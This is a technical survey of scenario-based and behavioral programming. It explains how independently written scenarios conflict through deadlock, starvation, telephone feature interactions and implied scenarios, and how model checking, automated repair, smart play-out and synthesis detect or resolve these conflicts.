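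Suppose a program must produce exactly 1,000 zeros and then ones forever. A single state machine needs about a thousand states to count the zeros. Their construction needs only 28, split among five b-threads that go around in cycles of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 states, taking one step for each zero. Dividing 1,000 by these five numbers leaves remainders of 0, 1, 0, 6 and 10. Each b-thread requests a one when its position in the cycle equals its remainder, and otherwise requests a zero and blocks the one. No smaller number has the same five remainders, so all five b-threads first request a one together after the thousandth zero, and from then on the program produces only ones.

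Blocking works as an "and" here, because a single b-thread that is out of position can block the one. A b-thread that has reached its position requests a one while also waiting for a zero, so it can move on if another zero occurs. Requesting works as an "or", which Harel and colleagues show with a different example, in which an event may happen as soon as any one of several conditions holds.

The paper presents succinctness as a reason to expect software that is easier to develop and maintain. The counting example makes that inference look risky, since "repeat 1,000 times" is a single line of code and far easier to understand than five cycles of prime length. Savings in states matter mostly to tools that analyze programs state by state. The paper also shows that if components can look at each other's internal states, as in the diagrams called statecharts, some programs become exponentially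 smaller than they are with b-threads. B-threads lack this access so that they stay independent of one another.

A set of charts can give a reader much less to read than an equivalent state machine. In an example by Bontemps, a system receives n different requests in any order and must answer them in the same order. One chart requires all the answers, and a small chart for each pair of requests keeps their answers in order. With ten requests, the charts have 521 positions in total. An ordinary state machine needs at least 3,628,800 states, one for each order in which the requests can arrive.

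### Events with numbers in them

So far, every event has been a name on a list, and the selection step has picked one name at a time. Katz, Marron and colleagues (2019) point out in *On-the-Fly Construction of Composite Events in Scenario-Based Modeling Using Constraint Solvers* that this suits a drone badly, because a drone can climb and turn at the same moment, each at any rate within a range. Listing every combination as a separate event would be clumsy, and the list could never be complete.

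They replace the list with variables. At each pause, a scenario contributes constraints on the variables, and a program called a constraint solver looks for values that satisfy them together. The solver is often an SMT solver, which can handle a mixture of logic and arithmetic. All the scenarios then learn the values, which play the role of the selected event. For the drone, v is the vertical rate and h the horizontal one, with positive values for climbing and turning right:

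- The drone's mechanics require −5 ≤ v ≤ 5 and −10 ≤ h ≤ 10.
- The navigation scenario wants a right turn, h ≥ 6.
- A sensor has detected an electrical wire ahead, so either h ≤ −3 or v ≥ 2.

One solution is h = 8 and v = 3, so the drone turns right and climbs over the wire. No single scenario specified this maneuver. It results from their combined constraints, whereas in standard behavioral programming a b-thread would have to request it. If no values satisfy all the constraints, the program deadlocks.

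The usual rule for events is a special case, in which the solver has to satisfy at least one request and none of the blocks. Katz and colleagues show that this rule can go wrong when applied to several variables. Suppose one scenario requests x₁ > 50 and another requests x₂ > 50. The solver needs to satisfy only one of them, so it may return x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 51. Whoever wrote the first scenario knew nothing about x₂ and would not have expected x₁ to be 0. Katz and colleagues suggest solving for each group of variables separately, or satisfying as many requests as possible.

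In *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) compared the solver with ordinary lists of events on three problems. In the first, a stepmother pours water into a circle of buckets and Cinderella empties neighboring ones to stop any from overflowing. The ordinary version needs a separate event for every combination of water levels, and its time and memory use grew exponentially with bucket size, while the solver version's stayed constant. The second problem involves flipping rows and columns of a grid of bits. Both versions' running times grew exponentially with grid size, but the solver version's grew much more slowly.

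The third problem was to find a point inside a circle but outside a polygon drawn in it, which gets harder as the polygon gains edges and fills more of the circle. The ordinary version, which tries points on an increasingly fine grid, was as fast as the solver or faster up to 164 edges, but its running time then rose sharply. The solver also used less memory. The solver is therefore the better choice when events combine several quantities, but it offers little benefit for a program with only a few actions. The wheeled robot that Corsi and colleagues trained, for example, needs only three event names.

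### Degrees, trade-offs and probabilities

The standard declarations can't express that one violation is worse than another, or that a small violation is acceptable if it prevents a large one. Soft blocks allow some ranking. Constraint solvers offer another method, which Katz and colleagues illustrate with a program that installs software packages. Some packages need others, and some can't be installed together. These rules are hard constraints, which the solver must satisfy. Keeping each package that is already on the computer is a soft constraint, and the solver satisfies as many of those as it can. It therefore installs what the user asked for and removes as few packages as possible. But a simple count treats all packages as equal, so unless somebody adds priorities, the solver would delete a package that the user needs every day to keep two that they have forgotten about.

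Rewards, like those on the blueberry b-thread in the pancake program, can express finer trade-offs. Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues also used them for a game on a grid of bits, in which an opponent flips rows and columns at random and the player tries to have as many bits as possible switched on at once. "As many as possible" doesn't correspond to any event that a b-thread could request or block. The trained player matched a simple greedy strategy on a three-by-three grid and beat it on the three larger sizes. However, rewards make scenarios less independent, because the effect of a reward of 1 depends on every other reward in the program.

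Describing probabilities and limiting them require different extensions. To describe them, programmers can write odds into a b-thread, as with the weighted coin. Yaacov and colleagues translate such programs into the language of PRISM, a tool that calculates exact probabilities. They tried this on the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens losing doors before a contestant makes a final choice. In their comparisons, PRISM found the exact answer before repeated simulation became accurate enough. With ten doors, though, the translation exceeded its two-hour limit once the host opened six of them. For the grid of bits, simulation handled larger boards than exact calculation did.

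A limit on probability, such as "the robot may collide in at most 1% of runs", is harder to express as a scenario. A b-thread follows only the run it is in, and a single run can't break such a limit, even if it ends in a collision. An engineer can calculate the probability for the whole program and compare it with the limit, but if the probability is too high, there is no particular event for a b-thread to block.

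## How do scenarios that are each reasonable come into conflict?

In the water program from *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, three hot and three cold pours can be ordered in four ways that satisfy the rule against two hot pours in a row. But the selection step picks one event at a time without planning ahead, so it can use up the cold pours too early. The program then deadlocks because add_hot requests HOT, control blocks it, and no b-thread requests any other event.

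The program has eight possible runs. Each contains exactly three moments when both HOT and COLD are allowed, and the choices at those moments determine the rest of the run. In the table, H stands for a hot pour and C for a cold one.

| Free choices | Run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| H, H, H | HCHCHC | complete |
| H, H, C | HCHCCH | complete |
| H, C, H | HCCHCH | complete |
| C, H, H | CHCHCH | complete |
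| H, C, C | HCCCH | stuck, one hot pour missing |
| C, H, C | CHCCH | stuck, one hot pour missing |
| C, C, H | CCHCH | stuck, one hot pour missing |
| C, C, C | CCCH | stuck, two hot pours missing |

Three hot pours need two cold ones between them, so the program has only one cold pour to spare. A run completes if COLD is picked at most once when both events are allowed. If each allowed event is equally likely, every run has a probability of ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8, and half of all runs get stuck.

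Larger batches are much less likely to complete. With n pours of each kind, there is still only one cold pour to spare, and the probability of completing is (n + 1)/2ⁿ, or about 1% for ten pours of each.

All eight runs obey the rule against two hot pours in a row. Someone who tested only that rule would find nothing wrong, even with a program that almost always stops early.

A deadlock is easy to notice because the program stops. The other conflicts can arise while the system seems to work: starvation, a "must" overridden by a "must not", a clash that occurs only when the environment behaves in certain ways, and behavior that nobody specified.

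### Trains that never come

Yaacov and colleagues built their railway crossing from eight requirements. The first four come from a benchmark that is more than 35 years old, and the rest describe the traffic on three lines:

- R1: On each line, a train approaches, enters and leaves in that order, and the next train doesn't approach until the previous one has left.
- R2: The barriers go down when a train approaches and up again as soon as possible.
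- R3: No train enters while the barriers are up.
- R4: The barriers don't go up while a train is between the approach sensor and the exit sensor.
- R5: A passenger train can come at any moment.
- R6: At least three freight trains come.
- R7: At least three maintenance trains come.
- R8: A maintenance train approaches between any two freight trains.

With R1 to R4 alone, the program does nothing because no b-thread requests an approaching train. R5 to R7 add the trains, and R8 represents a later request from the scheduler. Each requirement has its own b-thread, with a copy for each line where necessary.

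A model checker found a run in which a freight train approaches, the barriers go down, and an endless series of passenger trains then approaches, enters and leaves. The freight train never enters, although nothing blocks it. R4 requires the barriers to stay down until the freight train has left, so they never go up and drivers wait forever. The phrase "as soon as possible" in R2 sets no deadline for raising them.

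Starvation occurs when an event stays allowed but the selection step always picks something else. Choosing randomly among the allowed events would prevent this, because an event that stays allowed will almost certainly be picked eventually.

Random choice doesn't help with the conflict that R8 introduces. If F, M and P stand for approaching freight, maintenance and passenger trains, the run FMFMFM followed by endless P's is fine. But the program also allows MMMF followed by endless P's, which has one freight train instead of three, and FMMMF followed by endless P's, which has two. In both of these runs, no maintenance trains are left, so R8's b-thread blocks the next freight train forever. The "must not" in R8 overrides the "must" in R6, just as the rules that protect the berries can override the request for blueberries.

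Freight and maintenance trains correspond to hot and cold pours. There are three of each, and two freight trains can't come in a row. If only the b-threads for R5 to R8 are running and each allowed event is equally likely, the passenger trains only come in between the others, and half of all executions never reach a third freight train. The water program stops when this happens, but the crossing keeps running, so an observer would see a steady flow of trains and would have to count the freight trains to notice the fault.

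It is hard to say which b-thread is wrong. A fourth maintenance train would let the next freight train through, and R7 permits a fourth because it requires "at least three". But R7's b-thread requests exactly three, which is a sensible reading, and whoever wrote it had no reason to think about freight trains. Yaacov and colleagues trace the fault to R6's b-thread, which requests three freight trains but does not require that they pass. Their must-finish label would mark these runs as failures. The requirements are compatible, since FMFMFM satisfies R6, R7 and R8.

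### Conflicts that depend on the environment

The water and railway programs make every choice themselves, so a selection step that looked far enough ahead could avoid the bad runs. It can't when someone else makes the choice.

Suppose an air conditioner must come on within thirty seconds of a request for cooling, and must not come on within a minute of going off. A user switches it off and asks for cooling r seconds later. Counting from the switch-off, the first rule requires a start by r + 30 seconds and the second forbids a start before 60 seconds, so the machine can obey both only if r is at least 30. If the user switches it off by mistake and immediately asks for cooling again, it has to break one of the rules. A tester who always waits a few minutes between trials would never see the conflict.

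A set of scenarios is realizable if some system can satisfy it whatever its environment does. Each of the two air-conditioner rules is realizable alone, but the pair isn't. The pair becomes realizable if the designers assume that nobody asks for cooling within thirty seconds of switching off. Bontemps makes such assumptions an explicit part of a chart specification, and the system must meet its requirements only while the environment satisfies the assumptions. This makes clear what the system and its environment are each responsible for, but users can still ask for cooling too soon.

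The environment can also be a network. *Modeling and verification of a telecommunication application using live sequence charts* (Combes, Harel and Kugler, 2007) describes a model of Depannage, a France Telecom service that connects callers to a nearby doctor, fire brigade or car mechanic. The service locates the caller, looks up members in the area and tries their numbers. If nobody is available, the caller should reach a secretary. One requirement is that callers never end up in the voicemail of a member's mobile phone.

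Search, the component that places the calls, can't directly detect whether a person or a machine has answered. It relies on voicemail picking up quickly when a phone is disconnected. If the answer comes in less than one time unit, Search hangs up and tries another number. Otherwise, it connects the caller.

Combes and colleagues included a switch in their model that delays the network's reply by more than two time units. With the switch on, voicemail answers at once, but the notification reaches Search late, so Search treats the voicemail as a person. They had drawn this forbidden sequence as an anti-scenario, so the Play-Engine stopped the run and reported a violation. Every component had followed its own charts, but the charts for Search were reasonable only for a fast network.

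### Runs that no scenario contains

Search has to act on incomplete information because it has access only to the messages it sends and receives. When several components are limited in this way, together they can produce runs that appear in none of the charts, which researchers call implied scenarios.

Alur, Etessami and Yannakakis, in *Inference of Message Sequence Charts*, give the example of a nuclear power plant. The plant records the daily amounts of uranium fuel and nitric acid, which must be equal to avoid an accident. One client program increases both amounts by one unit, and another doubles both. The designer draws two charts. In the first, both increases come before both doublings, and in the second, both doublings come first. If each amount starts at 10, the first chart ends with 22 of each and the second with 21 of each.

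Now suppose the increase reaches the uranium record first, while the doubling reaches the acid record first. The plant ends up with 22 units of uranium and 21 of acid. Neither chart contains this run, but no component can detect the problem. The messages at the uranium record match the first chart, those at the acid record match the second, and the two clients don't communicate with each other.

Either chart alone would be safe, because both records could then enforce the same order. Adding the second chart made the unacceptable scenario possible. Alur and colleagues treat each chart as a sample of what the system should be able to do, so every new chart adds runs, sometimes including ones its author didn't draw. This can't happen with universal charts, which only remove runs.

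Loops in the specification can have the same effect. *Detecting Implied Scenarios in MSCs Using LTSA* (Uchitel, Kramer and Magee, 2001) describes a control unit that manages the pressure in a steam boiler. The control unit switches a sensor on and off, the sensor writes pressure readings to a database, and the control unit queries the database before sending a command to an actuator. According to the charts, the sensor must register a reading after each start before any query. But the sensor can start, register a reading, stop and start again, and the control unit can then query the database before the sensor registers a new reading. The control unit then acts on the reading from before the restart.

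The control unit gets no message when the sensor writes to the database, so it can't detect whether a new reading has arrived. The database gets no message when the sensor starts or stops, so it can't detect that its reading is old. Uchitel and colleagues prove that any set of components that can perform all the charted runs, using only the charted messages, can also perform this run. Reprogramming the components therefore can't prevent it, and the designers have to change the charts, for example by adding a message that notifies the database of each restart.

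Uchitel and colleagues point out that an implied scenario may also be harmless, or even a useful case that nobody thought to draw. Their tool can find implied scenarios, but people have to decide whether they want them.

A behavioral program that runs in one place avoids this particular problem because its selection step checks every b-thread before each event. A single b-thread for the boiler could wait for the sensor to start and then block queries until a reading arrives. This would work only if the control unit, sensor and database all submitted their events to the same selection step. If engineers spread the scenarios over separate machines, each machine again has information only about its own part.

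### When can separate components follow the charts exactly?

Alur and colleagues showed that it is computationally hard (coNP-complete) to check whether some set of components can produce exactly the runs in a finite set of charts without loops. If the components must also never deadlock, the check takes only polynomial time. When the check fails, their algorithm returns missing pieces of behavior for the designer to accept or rule out. Papers on message sequence charts also call this question "realizability", although it concerns components that each see only part of the system rather than an unpredictable environment.

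Loops can make even a simple specification impossible for any set of finite-state components to implement. *High-Level Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Fortin and Gastin, 2025) gives an example in which, in each round of a loop, process 1 sends a message to process 2 and process 3 sends one to process 4. A complete run must therefore contain as many messages from process 1 as from process 3. But the two pairs never communicate with each other, so they cannot ensure that they complete the same number of rounds.

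Their main result is that this kind of obstacle disappears if every loop is connected, meaning that all the events in any repeatable stretch are linked by messages or by their order within a process. An algorithm can then turn the charts into communicating machines with exactly the specified behavior, even if any number of messages can be in transit. The machines may attach extra information to their messages, which the components in Alur and colleagues' framework can't do.

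However, the machines may have to guess between alternatives, and preventing deadlocks requires further conditions. Bollig and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every specification of this kind, whether it allows any complete run. An engineer could therefore translate the charts into machines correctly and still not know whether the machines can complete a run.

A similar problem arises in testing when testers can observe only parts of a distributed system (Bhateja and Mukund, 2008). Their observations can combine into implied scenarios, so every local record may look correct when the run as a whole is not. Bontemps proved that no general algorithm can construct correct components whenever they exist for charts that specify open distributed systems, where components also interact with an environment.

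### What telephone engineers learned

Telephone companies had to deal with such conflicts in systems that millions of people used. In Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, a feature is an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose, and a system organized by features has the form

B + F₁ + F₂ + F₃ + …

where B is the basic service. Features became possible in the 1960s, when computers began to control telephone switches. A behavioral program has much the same form, with b-threads in place of features, and the attraction is the same: different people can write the parts at different times.

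Conflicts arise because features change one another's behavior, which engineers call feature interaction. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, examined eight common features, including call waiting, three-way calling and emergency calls. Of the 28 possible pairs, 20 had at least one specified interaction, and there were 37 interactions in total. Engineers already knew about these interactions and had written them down, so the count excludes any that were still undiscovered.

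Many conflicts between telephone features arose because the features shared a small set of signals. Briefly pressing the hook of a telephone sends a signal called "flash". For a customer with three-way calling, flash opens a second line and then joins the two calls. For a customer with call waiting, it switches between two callers. Suppose a customer with both features is talking to one person when another calls. Flash could mean "switch to the new caller" or "bring the new caller into the conversation", and the telephone has no separate signal for each. The network's software usually resolved such conflicts by disabling one feature while the other was active.

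A b-thread that waits for flash would have the same problem, because an event is only a name. If flash means different things in two b-threads that wait for it, both still resume when it occurs. The robot with uneven wheels went wrong for a similar reason, because one set of turns satisfied two requests with different purposes.

Griffeth's household regularly ran into a stranger interaction. Somebody would check the voicemail, hang up for too short a time and dial another number. The system treated the brief hang-up as a flash, which put the voicemail on hold. When the second call ended, the telephone rang, and whoever answered heard the voicemail menu. Ringing normally means that someone is calling, but another feature also used it to signal that a call was on hold.

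One feature can also make another useless. Automatic callback redials a busy number once it is free. According to *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), a caller can't use it if the busy person has call waiting, unless another caller is already waiting. Call waiting lets a second call ring through, so the caller normally doesn't get the busy signal that automatic callback needs.

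In the most worrying interactions, one feature provides a way around another. Parents can use call screening to block certain numbers from the home telephone. A teenager can then set the telephone's call forwarding to a blocked number and dial home. If screening checks only the dialed number, the call goes through. Screening still works as described, but call forwarding has added another way to reach a number.

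Combes and colleagues found an interaction of this kind in Depannage without having to build the service. They drew the unwanted outcome, a caller connected to a member's voicemail, as an existential chart and used a tool to check whether any run could complete it without violating the universal charts. The tool proved that none could, presumably with the extra network delay switched off. When they added a chart for call forwarding, the tool found a run that ended in voicemail.

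They attribute the failure to timing. Forwarding probably takes long enough for the voicemail's answer to look like a person's. The chart for call forwarding doesn't mention voicemail, and the charts for Search don't mention forwarding. The proof covered only a simplified model of about 30 charts, whereas the Play-Engine could run the fuller model of about 100. This case shows that a small addition can make a proved property fail, but it can't rule out other interactions in the full service.

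### Independent text, dependent effects

The control b-thread, R8 and the chart for call forwarding were all added without changing any existing scenario. This supports the claim that scenarios are independent, in the sense that an engineer can write, read and delete each one separately. But the whole set determines whether the last hot pour happens or a caller reaches a doctor.

Checking scenarios in pairs, as the telephone engineers did, quickly becomes a lot of work, since a hundred scenarios form 4,950 pairs. Pairwise checks can also be wrong. The scenarios add_hot and control always get stuck after a single pour when they run without add_cold, but the full program can finish. Pairwise checks can miss conflicts too. If three rules each forbid a different one of a robot's three moves, any two of them leave a move available, but the robot can't move when all three apply at once.

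A prohibition that always holds may still cover the wrong event. Depannage and call screening each allowed an outcome that people wanted to avoid, because neither blocked it directly. Search inferred voicemail from the speed of an answer, and screening checked the number that the caller dialed instead of the number that the call reached.

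## Can conflicts be found and repaired in advance?

Checking scenarios in pairs can mislead, so a reliable check has to run all of them together. A model checker does this by exploring every combination of states that the scenarios can reach. In the water program, a combined state consists of the separate counts of hot and cold pours so far and whether control is blocking HOT. The program can reach 19 such states, two of which are deadlocks.

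The checker explores states rather than runs because many runs pass through the same state, and what can happen next depends only on the state. With 20 pours of each kind, the program has more than a million possible runs but only 461 states. When the checker reaches a bad state, it returns a counterexample, the sequence of events that led there.

Programmers can check other prohibitions by adding a b-thread that marks a state as bad once the forbidden sequence has happened. Liveness needs a different search because no single state violates a liveness requirement. The checker looks for a loop in which some b-thread stays in a must-finish state throughout. At the railway crossing, such a loop occurs when passenger trains keep arriving and a freight train waits forever.

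### How far an exhaustive search can go

The states of separate b-threads multiply, so ten b-threads with ten states each can have up to ten billion combined states. *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests a symbolic checker, which describes large sets of states with logical formulas instead of listing them one by one. The checker explores each b-thread separately and translates it into a module for a standard checking tool, which then combines the modules. The paper compares this checker with the explicit one in BPjs, which lists the states individually.

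Both checkers can run a full search, which covers every reachable state, or a bounded search, which covers only a fixed number of steps. The table gives times for some of the test programs, with a limit of 60 minutes and 16 GB of memory. The dining philosophers are a standard exercise in which people seated in a circle share forks and can all end up waiting for one another.

| Program | Events | States | Full, symbolic | Full, explicit | Bounded, symbolic | Bounded, explicit |
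|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, 90 portions, two cold b-threads | 3 | 8,462 | 5.3 s | 215.6 s | 99.1 s | 102.0 s |
| Water, 90 portions, three cold b-threads | 4 | 519,151 | 7.4 s | timeout | 121.5 s | timeout |
| Six philosophers | 36 | 30,862 | timeout | 56.8 s | 8.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Nine philosophers | 54 | 3,299,501 | timeout | out of memory | 11.2 s | 5.8 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 21 | 69,502 | timeout | 1,852.1 s | 26.1 s | 750.6 s |

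The full symbolic search performed very well on programs with few events, even when they had many states, but it timed out on all three programs with more than 20 events. The explicit search performed poorly mainly on programs with many states. Neither completed a full search for nine philosophers. The bounded searches took seconds, but they can't find a deadlock that takes more steps to reach than the bound allows.

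All these programs satisfied the requirements they were tested on, so the times are for searches that found no violations. Tic-tac-toe is tiny compared with real software, and the only full search that finished took half an hour.

### Repairing a program with more scenarios

In behavioral programming, the natural response to a counterexample is to add a b-thread that prevents it. Yaacov and colleagues tried this on their railway program after the model checker found the endless passenger trains. For the first six rounds, their initial patch required some other train to approach between any two passenger trains. This caused a new deadlock. Once the freight and maintenance trains had all come, the patch could keep blocking passenger trains while it waited for a train that no b-thread would request. Even with the patch, R8 could still block the remaining freight trains forever.

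After some more attempts, they arrived at the b-thread that schedules one train of each kind per round for three rounds. It keeps all four acceptable orders of the freight and maintenance trains, so it over-specifies only the passenger trains. The model checker found no violation because R5, which lets passenger trains come at any moment, is a "may" requirement. R5's b-thread requests passenger trains, but nothing in the program treats a delayed one as a failure. Repairs can easily remove permissions like this, since checking for bad runs doesn't reveal when an acceptable run is no longer possible.

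Harel, Katz and colleagues automated the writing of patches in *Non-Intrusive Repair of Reactive Programs* (2012) and gave a fuller account in *Non-Intrusive Repair of Safety and Liveness Violations in Reactive Programs* (2014). For a program without loops, their method has three steps:

1. The model checker collects every run that leads to a bad state, instead of stopping at the first.
2. It also marks a state as bad if every event allowed there leads to a bad state. Otherwise, a patch could simply move the deadlock to an earlier point.
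3. For each bad run, the tool adds a b-thread that waits for the run's events in order and blocks the last event under the program's control. If the program departs from the sequence, the patch ends without blocking anything.

For the water program with three pours of each kind, this method gives three patches:

- If the run starts with C, block the next C.
- If it starts with HCC, block the next C.
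- If it starts with CHC, block the next C.

Together they remove the four runs that get stuck and keep the four that complete. Harel and colleagues proved that a patch affects only runs that begin with the patch's sequence, so it can't damage a distant part of the program.

The three patches are short, but none of them includes the cause of the problem, which is that there is only one spare cold pour. If somebody later adds a fourth cold pour, starting with CC becomes harmless, but the first patch still forbids it.

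Harel and colleagues tested their tool on a tic-tac-toe program from which they had removed the b-threads that defend against double attacks. The tool generated 26 patches, and the model checker then confirmed that the program never loses. One of the patches waits for X to take a corner, O the center and X the opposite corner, and then blocks O from taking one of the remaining corners. Experienced players know this trap, in which a corner move by O lets X threaten two lines at once. The patch contains only four moves with their coordinates, so a reader has to work out the general lesson. They suggest that programmers merge such patches by hand into fewer, more general ones.

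This kind of repair can't resolve every conflict, because it only adds prohibitions and can only block events that the program controls. For example, the air conditioner must start within thirty seconds of a request but not within a minute of going off. Suppose it starts on request, and the user switches it off and immediately asks for cooling again. The last event the machine controlled was the start, and blocking that would break the thirty-second rule for the first request. Adding prohibitions can't fix this, so somebody has to relax one of the rules or make an assumption about the user.

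Repair takes more computation than ordinary model checking, and the extra amount grows in proportion to Υ·D², where Υ is the number of bad runs and D is the depth of the state graph. A program that is almost right therefore takes much less computation to repair than one that is mostly wrong. If the program has loops, there can be infinitely many bad runs, so a patch has to follow a map of states instead of a list of events, which makes it harder to read. For liveness, the patch blocks an event only with a small probability, to move the program out of a bad loop without permanently ruling out other acceptable runs.

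Von Essen and Jobstmann (2015), in *Program repair without regret*, try to limit how much a repair changes by looking for a repaired program that stays close to the original in both behavior and code.

### Looking ahead while the program runs

An engine can also avoid some conflicts by choosing more carefully among the events the scenarios already allow. Smart play-out, by Harel and colleagues, runs a model checker after each user action to plan a single superstep, which is everything the system does before the next external event.

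The engine uses the model checker to try to prove that at least one universal chart will always be active. A counterexample is a chain of events that completes all the active charts without violating any of them, so the engine carries out that chain. If the checker proves the claim, no correct chain exists.

In one example, a chart requires that pressing a phone's power button turn the display green, turn it red and open the antenna. A second chart requires the display to be green when the antenna opens. The original Play-Engine might turn the display red too early, but smart play-out finds an order that works, opening the antenna after the display turns green and before it turns red. In another example, two charts respond to the opening of the phone's cover. One requires the time to appear before the background changes, and the other requires the opposite order. Smart play-out proves that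 no superstep satisfies both. This proof applies to all the active charts together, so the engineer still has to find the two that conflict.

The search can also satisfy charts in an unhelpful way. Harel and colleagues noticed that the model checker tended to break off precharts, so that the charts would impose no obligations. Damm and Harel had pointed out this weakness of universal charts.

Smart play-out took less than a second per superstep on the phone model, which had about 35 charts. It was this fast partly because the engine leaves out charts that can't become active in the current superstep. But *Synthesizing reactive systems from LSC requirements using the play-engine* (Kugler, Plock and Pnueli, 2007) points out that the guarantee covers only the current superstep.

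Harel and Segall (2012), in *Synthesis from scenario-based specifications*, show how smart play-out can fail in a model of an elevator in a three-story building. One chart requires the elevator to be on the second floor if the user acts while all the button lights are off. Smart play-out serves the requested floors, completes every active chart and then stops, leaving the elevator wherever it is. If that isn't the second floor, the user's next action causes a violation because the elevator can no longer move there in time.

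Looking two supersteps ahead would avoid this violation, but no fixed number of supersteps is enough for every program. In *On the Power of Play-Out for Scenario-Based Programs*, Harel, Kantor and Maoz used an infinite series of programs to prove that smart play-out is strictly weaker than full synthesis, which plans for everything the environment might ever do.

### Playing against the environment

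Synthesis starts from the difference between satisfiable and realizable. A set of scenarios is satisfiable if at least one run meets all of them. The air conditioner's two rules aren't realizable, but they are satisfiable because the user might wait a few minutes before asking for cooling again.

Harel and Kugler expressed realizability in terms of runs, as Harel and colleagues describe in their survey of live sequence charts. A set of charts is consistent if a finite-state machine can recognize some non-empty set of runs with three properties. Every run in the set satisfies all the universal charts, each existential chart is followed by at least one run, and whatever message the environment sends next, the run can continue within the set. Harel and Kugler proved that charts are consistent exactly when some system can satisfy them. They called such charts "satisfiable", but the usual term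 is "realizable". The air conditioner fails the third property because an immediate request for cooling leaves no acceptable way to continue.

Harel and Segall treat synthesis as a game between the system and its environment. The system makes any finite number of moves and then yields, the environment makes one move, and this repeats forever. A winning strategy satisfies the charts whatever the environment does, so it can serve as the program. If the system has no winning strategy, the charts are unrealizable.

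They define winning in two ways. With GF for "again and again, forever", the main conditions are:

- Global: GF(all charts are inactive)
- Local: GF(chart 1 is inactive) ∧ GF(chart 2 is inactive) ∧ …

A chart is inactive when it has no unfinished obligation. Under the global condition, the system must repeatedly reach moments when it has no unfinished obligations. Under the local condition, it must finish each obligation, but others may always be open. Both conditions also require the system to keep yielding to the environment. Yaacov and colleagues' two versions of Sokoban differ in the same way.

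The basic elevator has 18 charts. Harel and Segall also tried adding three charts for a vent and one for the rule about the second floor:

| Charts | Global: time | Global: states | Local: time | Local: states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (18) | 54 s | 81 | 62 s | 4,071 |
| With vent (21) | 10 s | unrealizable | 147 s | 29,890 |
| With second-floor rule (19) | 95 s | 120 | 83 s | 10,709 |
| With both (22) | 12 s | unrealizable | 188 s | 75,742 |

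The two basic elevators behave differently, although both satisfy all 18 charts. Once the global one sets off, it visits every requested floor and turns off all the lights before it responds to another button press. The local one often accepts new presses after reaching a floor. No chart specifies how soon the elevator must accept new presses, so this difference, which passengers would notice, came from a technical choice about the winning condition.

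The vent must keep switching between horizontal and vertical while its switch is on. If the user leaves it on forever, at least one of the vent's charts is always active, so the global condition cannot be met. The local condition can. An "unrealizable" result may therefore come from how success is defined rather than from a conflict between things people want.

The game also assumes that the system can finish its superstep before the environment moves again. Harel and Segall note that many specifications were unrealizable in earlier work without this assumption. They describe their method as far from ready for large specifications, and it doesn't yet support time.

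Bontemps and Schobbens worked out how hard these problems are in the worst case. The table gives the results that Harel and colleagues collect in their survey.

| Problem | One central system | Separate components |
|---|---|---|
| Check a finished system that runs without an environment | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Check a finished system that interacts with an environment | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
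| Decide whether a correct system exists | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |

For the coNP-complete problem, a violation is easy to confirm once found, but all known methods of ruling one out can take exponential time. PSPACE-complete problems, such as planning a single superstep in smart play-out, need only a moderate amount of memory, but all known methods for solving them can also take exponential time. Every algorithm for an EXPTIME-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case, and no algorithm for an undecidable problem gives the right answer every time.

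Bontemps found that all these problems remain hard even for simple charts, those without alternatives, conditions, loops or events that can happen in either order. For separate components, he offers a method that may fail to build a component even when a correct one exists. Scenarios that share one selection step fall into the central column, so deciding whether they can work together takes a great deal of computation but is possible.

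### Building liveness into event selection

Yaacov and colleagues built two selection methods that take account of must-finish labels.

The first turns the program into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that accepts infinite runs that keep returning to certain states. For each b-thread i, Fᵢ is the set of combined states in which that b-thread is not in a must-finish state. A run is live if it visits every Fᵢ infinitely often. An algorithm finds groups of states that the program can cycle through forever and that include at least one state from every Fᵢ. A state is winning if the program can reach such a group from it. The selection step then excludes any event that leads out of the winning states and chooses freely among the rest.

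At the railway crossing, this would rule out a second maintenance train before the first freight train, because the one remaining maintenance train couldn't separate three freight trains. Unlike the scheduling patch, it would allow any number of passenger trains in the meantime. Every live run remains possible, so the method avoids over-specification. However, unless the program chooses at random, it could pick passenger trains forever without leaving the winning states.

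The second method uses a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. In the version with one must-finish requirement, the program receives a reward of −1 when it enters a must-finish state from outside, +1 when it leaves for a state without the label, and 0 otherwise. If it starts outside, its total reward so far is always 0 outside must-finish states and −1 inside them. Q\*(s, e) is the highest discounted future reward available after choosing event e in state s. The selection step allows e if

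(total reward so far) + Q\*(s, e) > −1.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and an event leads into a must-finish state. If the program can leave three steps later and then stay out, the future reward is −1 + 0.9³ = −0.271, so the selection step allows the event. If the program can never leave, the future reward is exactly −1, so the selection step blocks the event. Once the program is inside, its total is −1, so Q\* has to be positive for an event to be allowed, which is only possible if the program can leave.

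Yaacov and colleagues proved that every live run passes this test at every step. They also proved that a program choosing uniformly at random among the events that pass produces a live run with probability 1. While the program is in a must-finish state, each event that passes leaves a path out of it, and random choices will eventually follow one. If the requirements can't all be met, no event passes. Programmers then know that the requirements conflict, but not which one to change.

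The margin can be very small. If the way out takes 100 steps, the future reward is about −0.99997, which is easy to confuse with −1 if the calculation is imprecise. Yaacov and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by adding random noise to the Q\* values for 20 Sokoban boards. To handle several requirements, they added up the rewards for each, a shortcut they haven't proved correct. It was almost as resistant to noise as the single-requirement version and took about as long to compute, whereas the Büchi method slowed down with several requirements.

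Both methods assume that the program chooses every event. This suits Sokoban, where only the player moves. But the controller of a real crossing can't decide when trains approach, so it couldn't hold back the second maintenance train. Harel and Segall's game does allow for events the program doesn't control.

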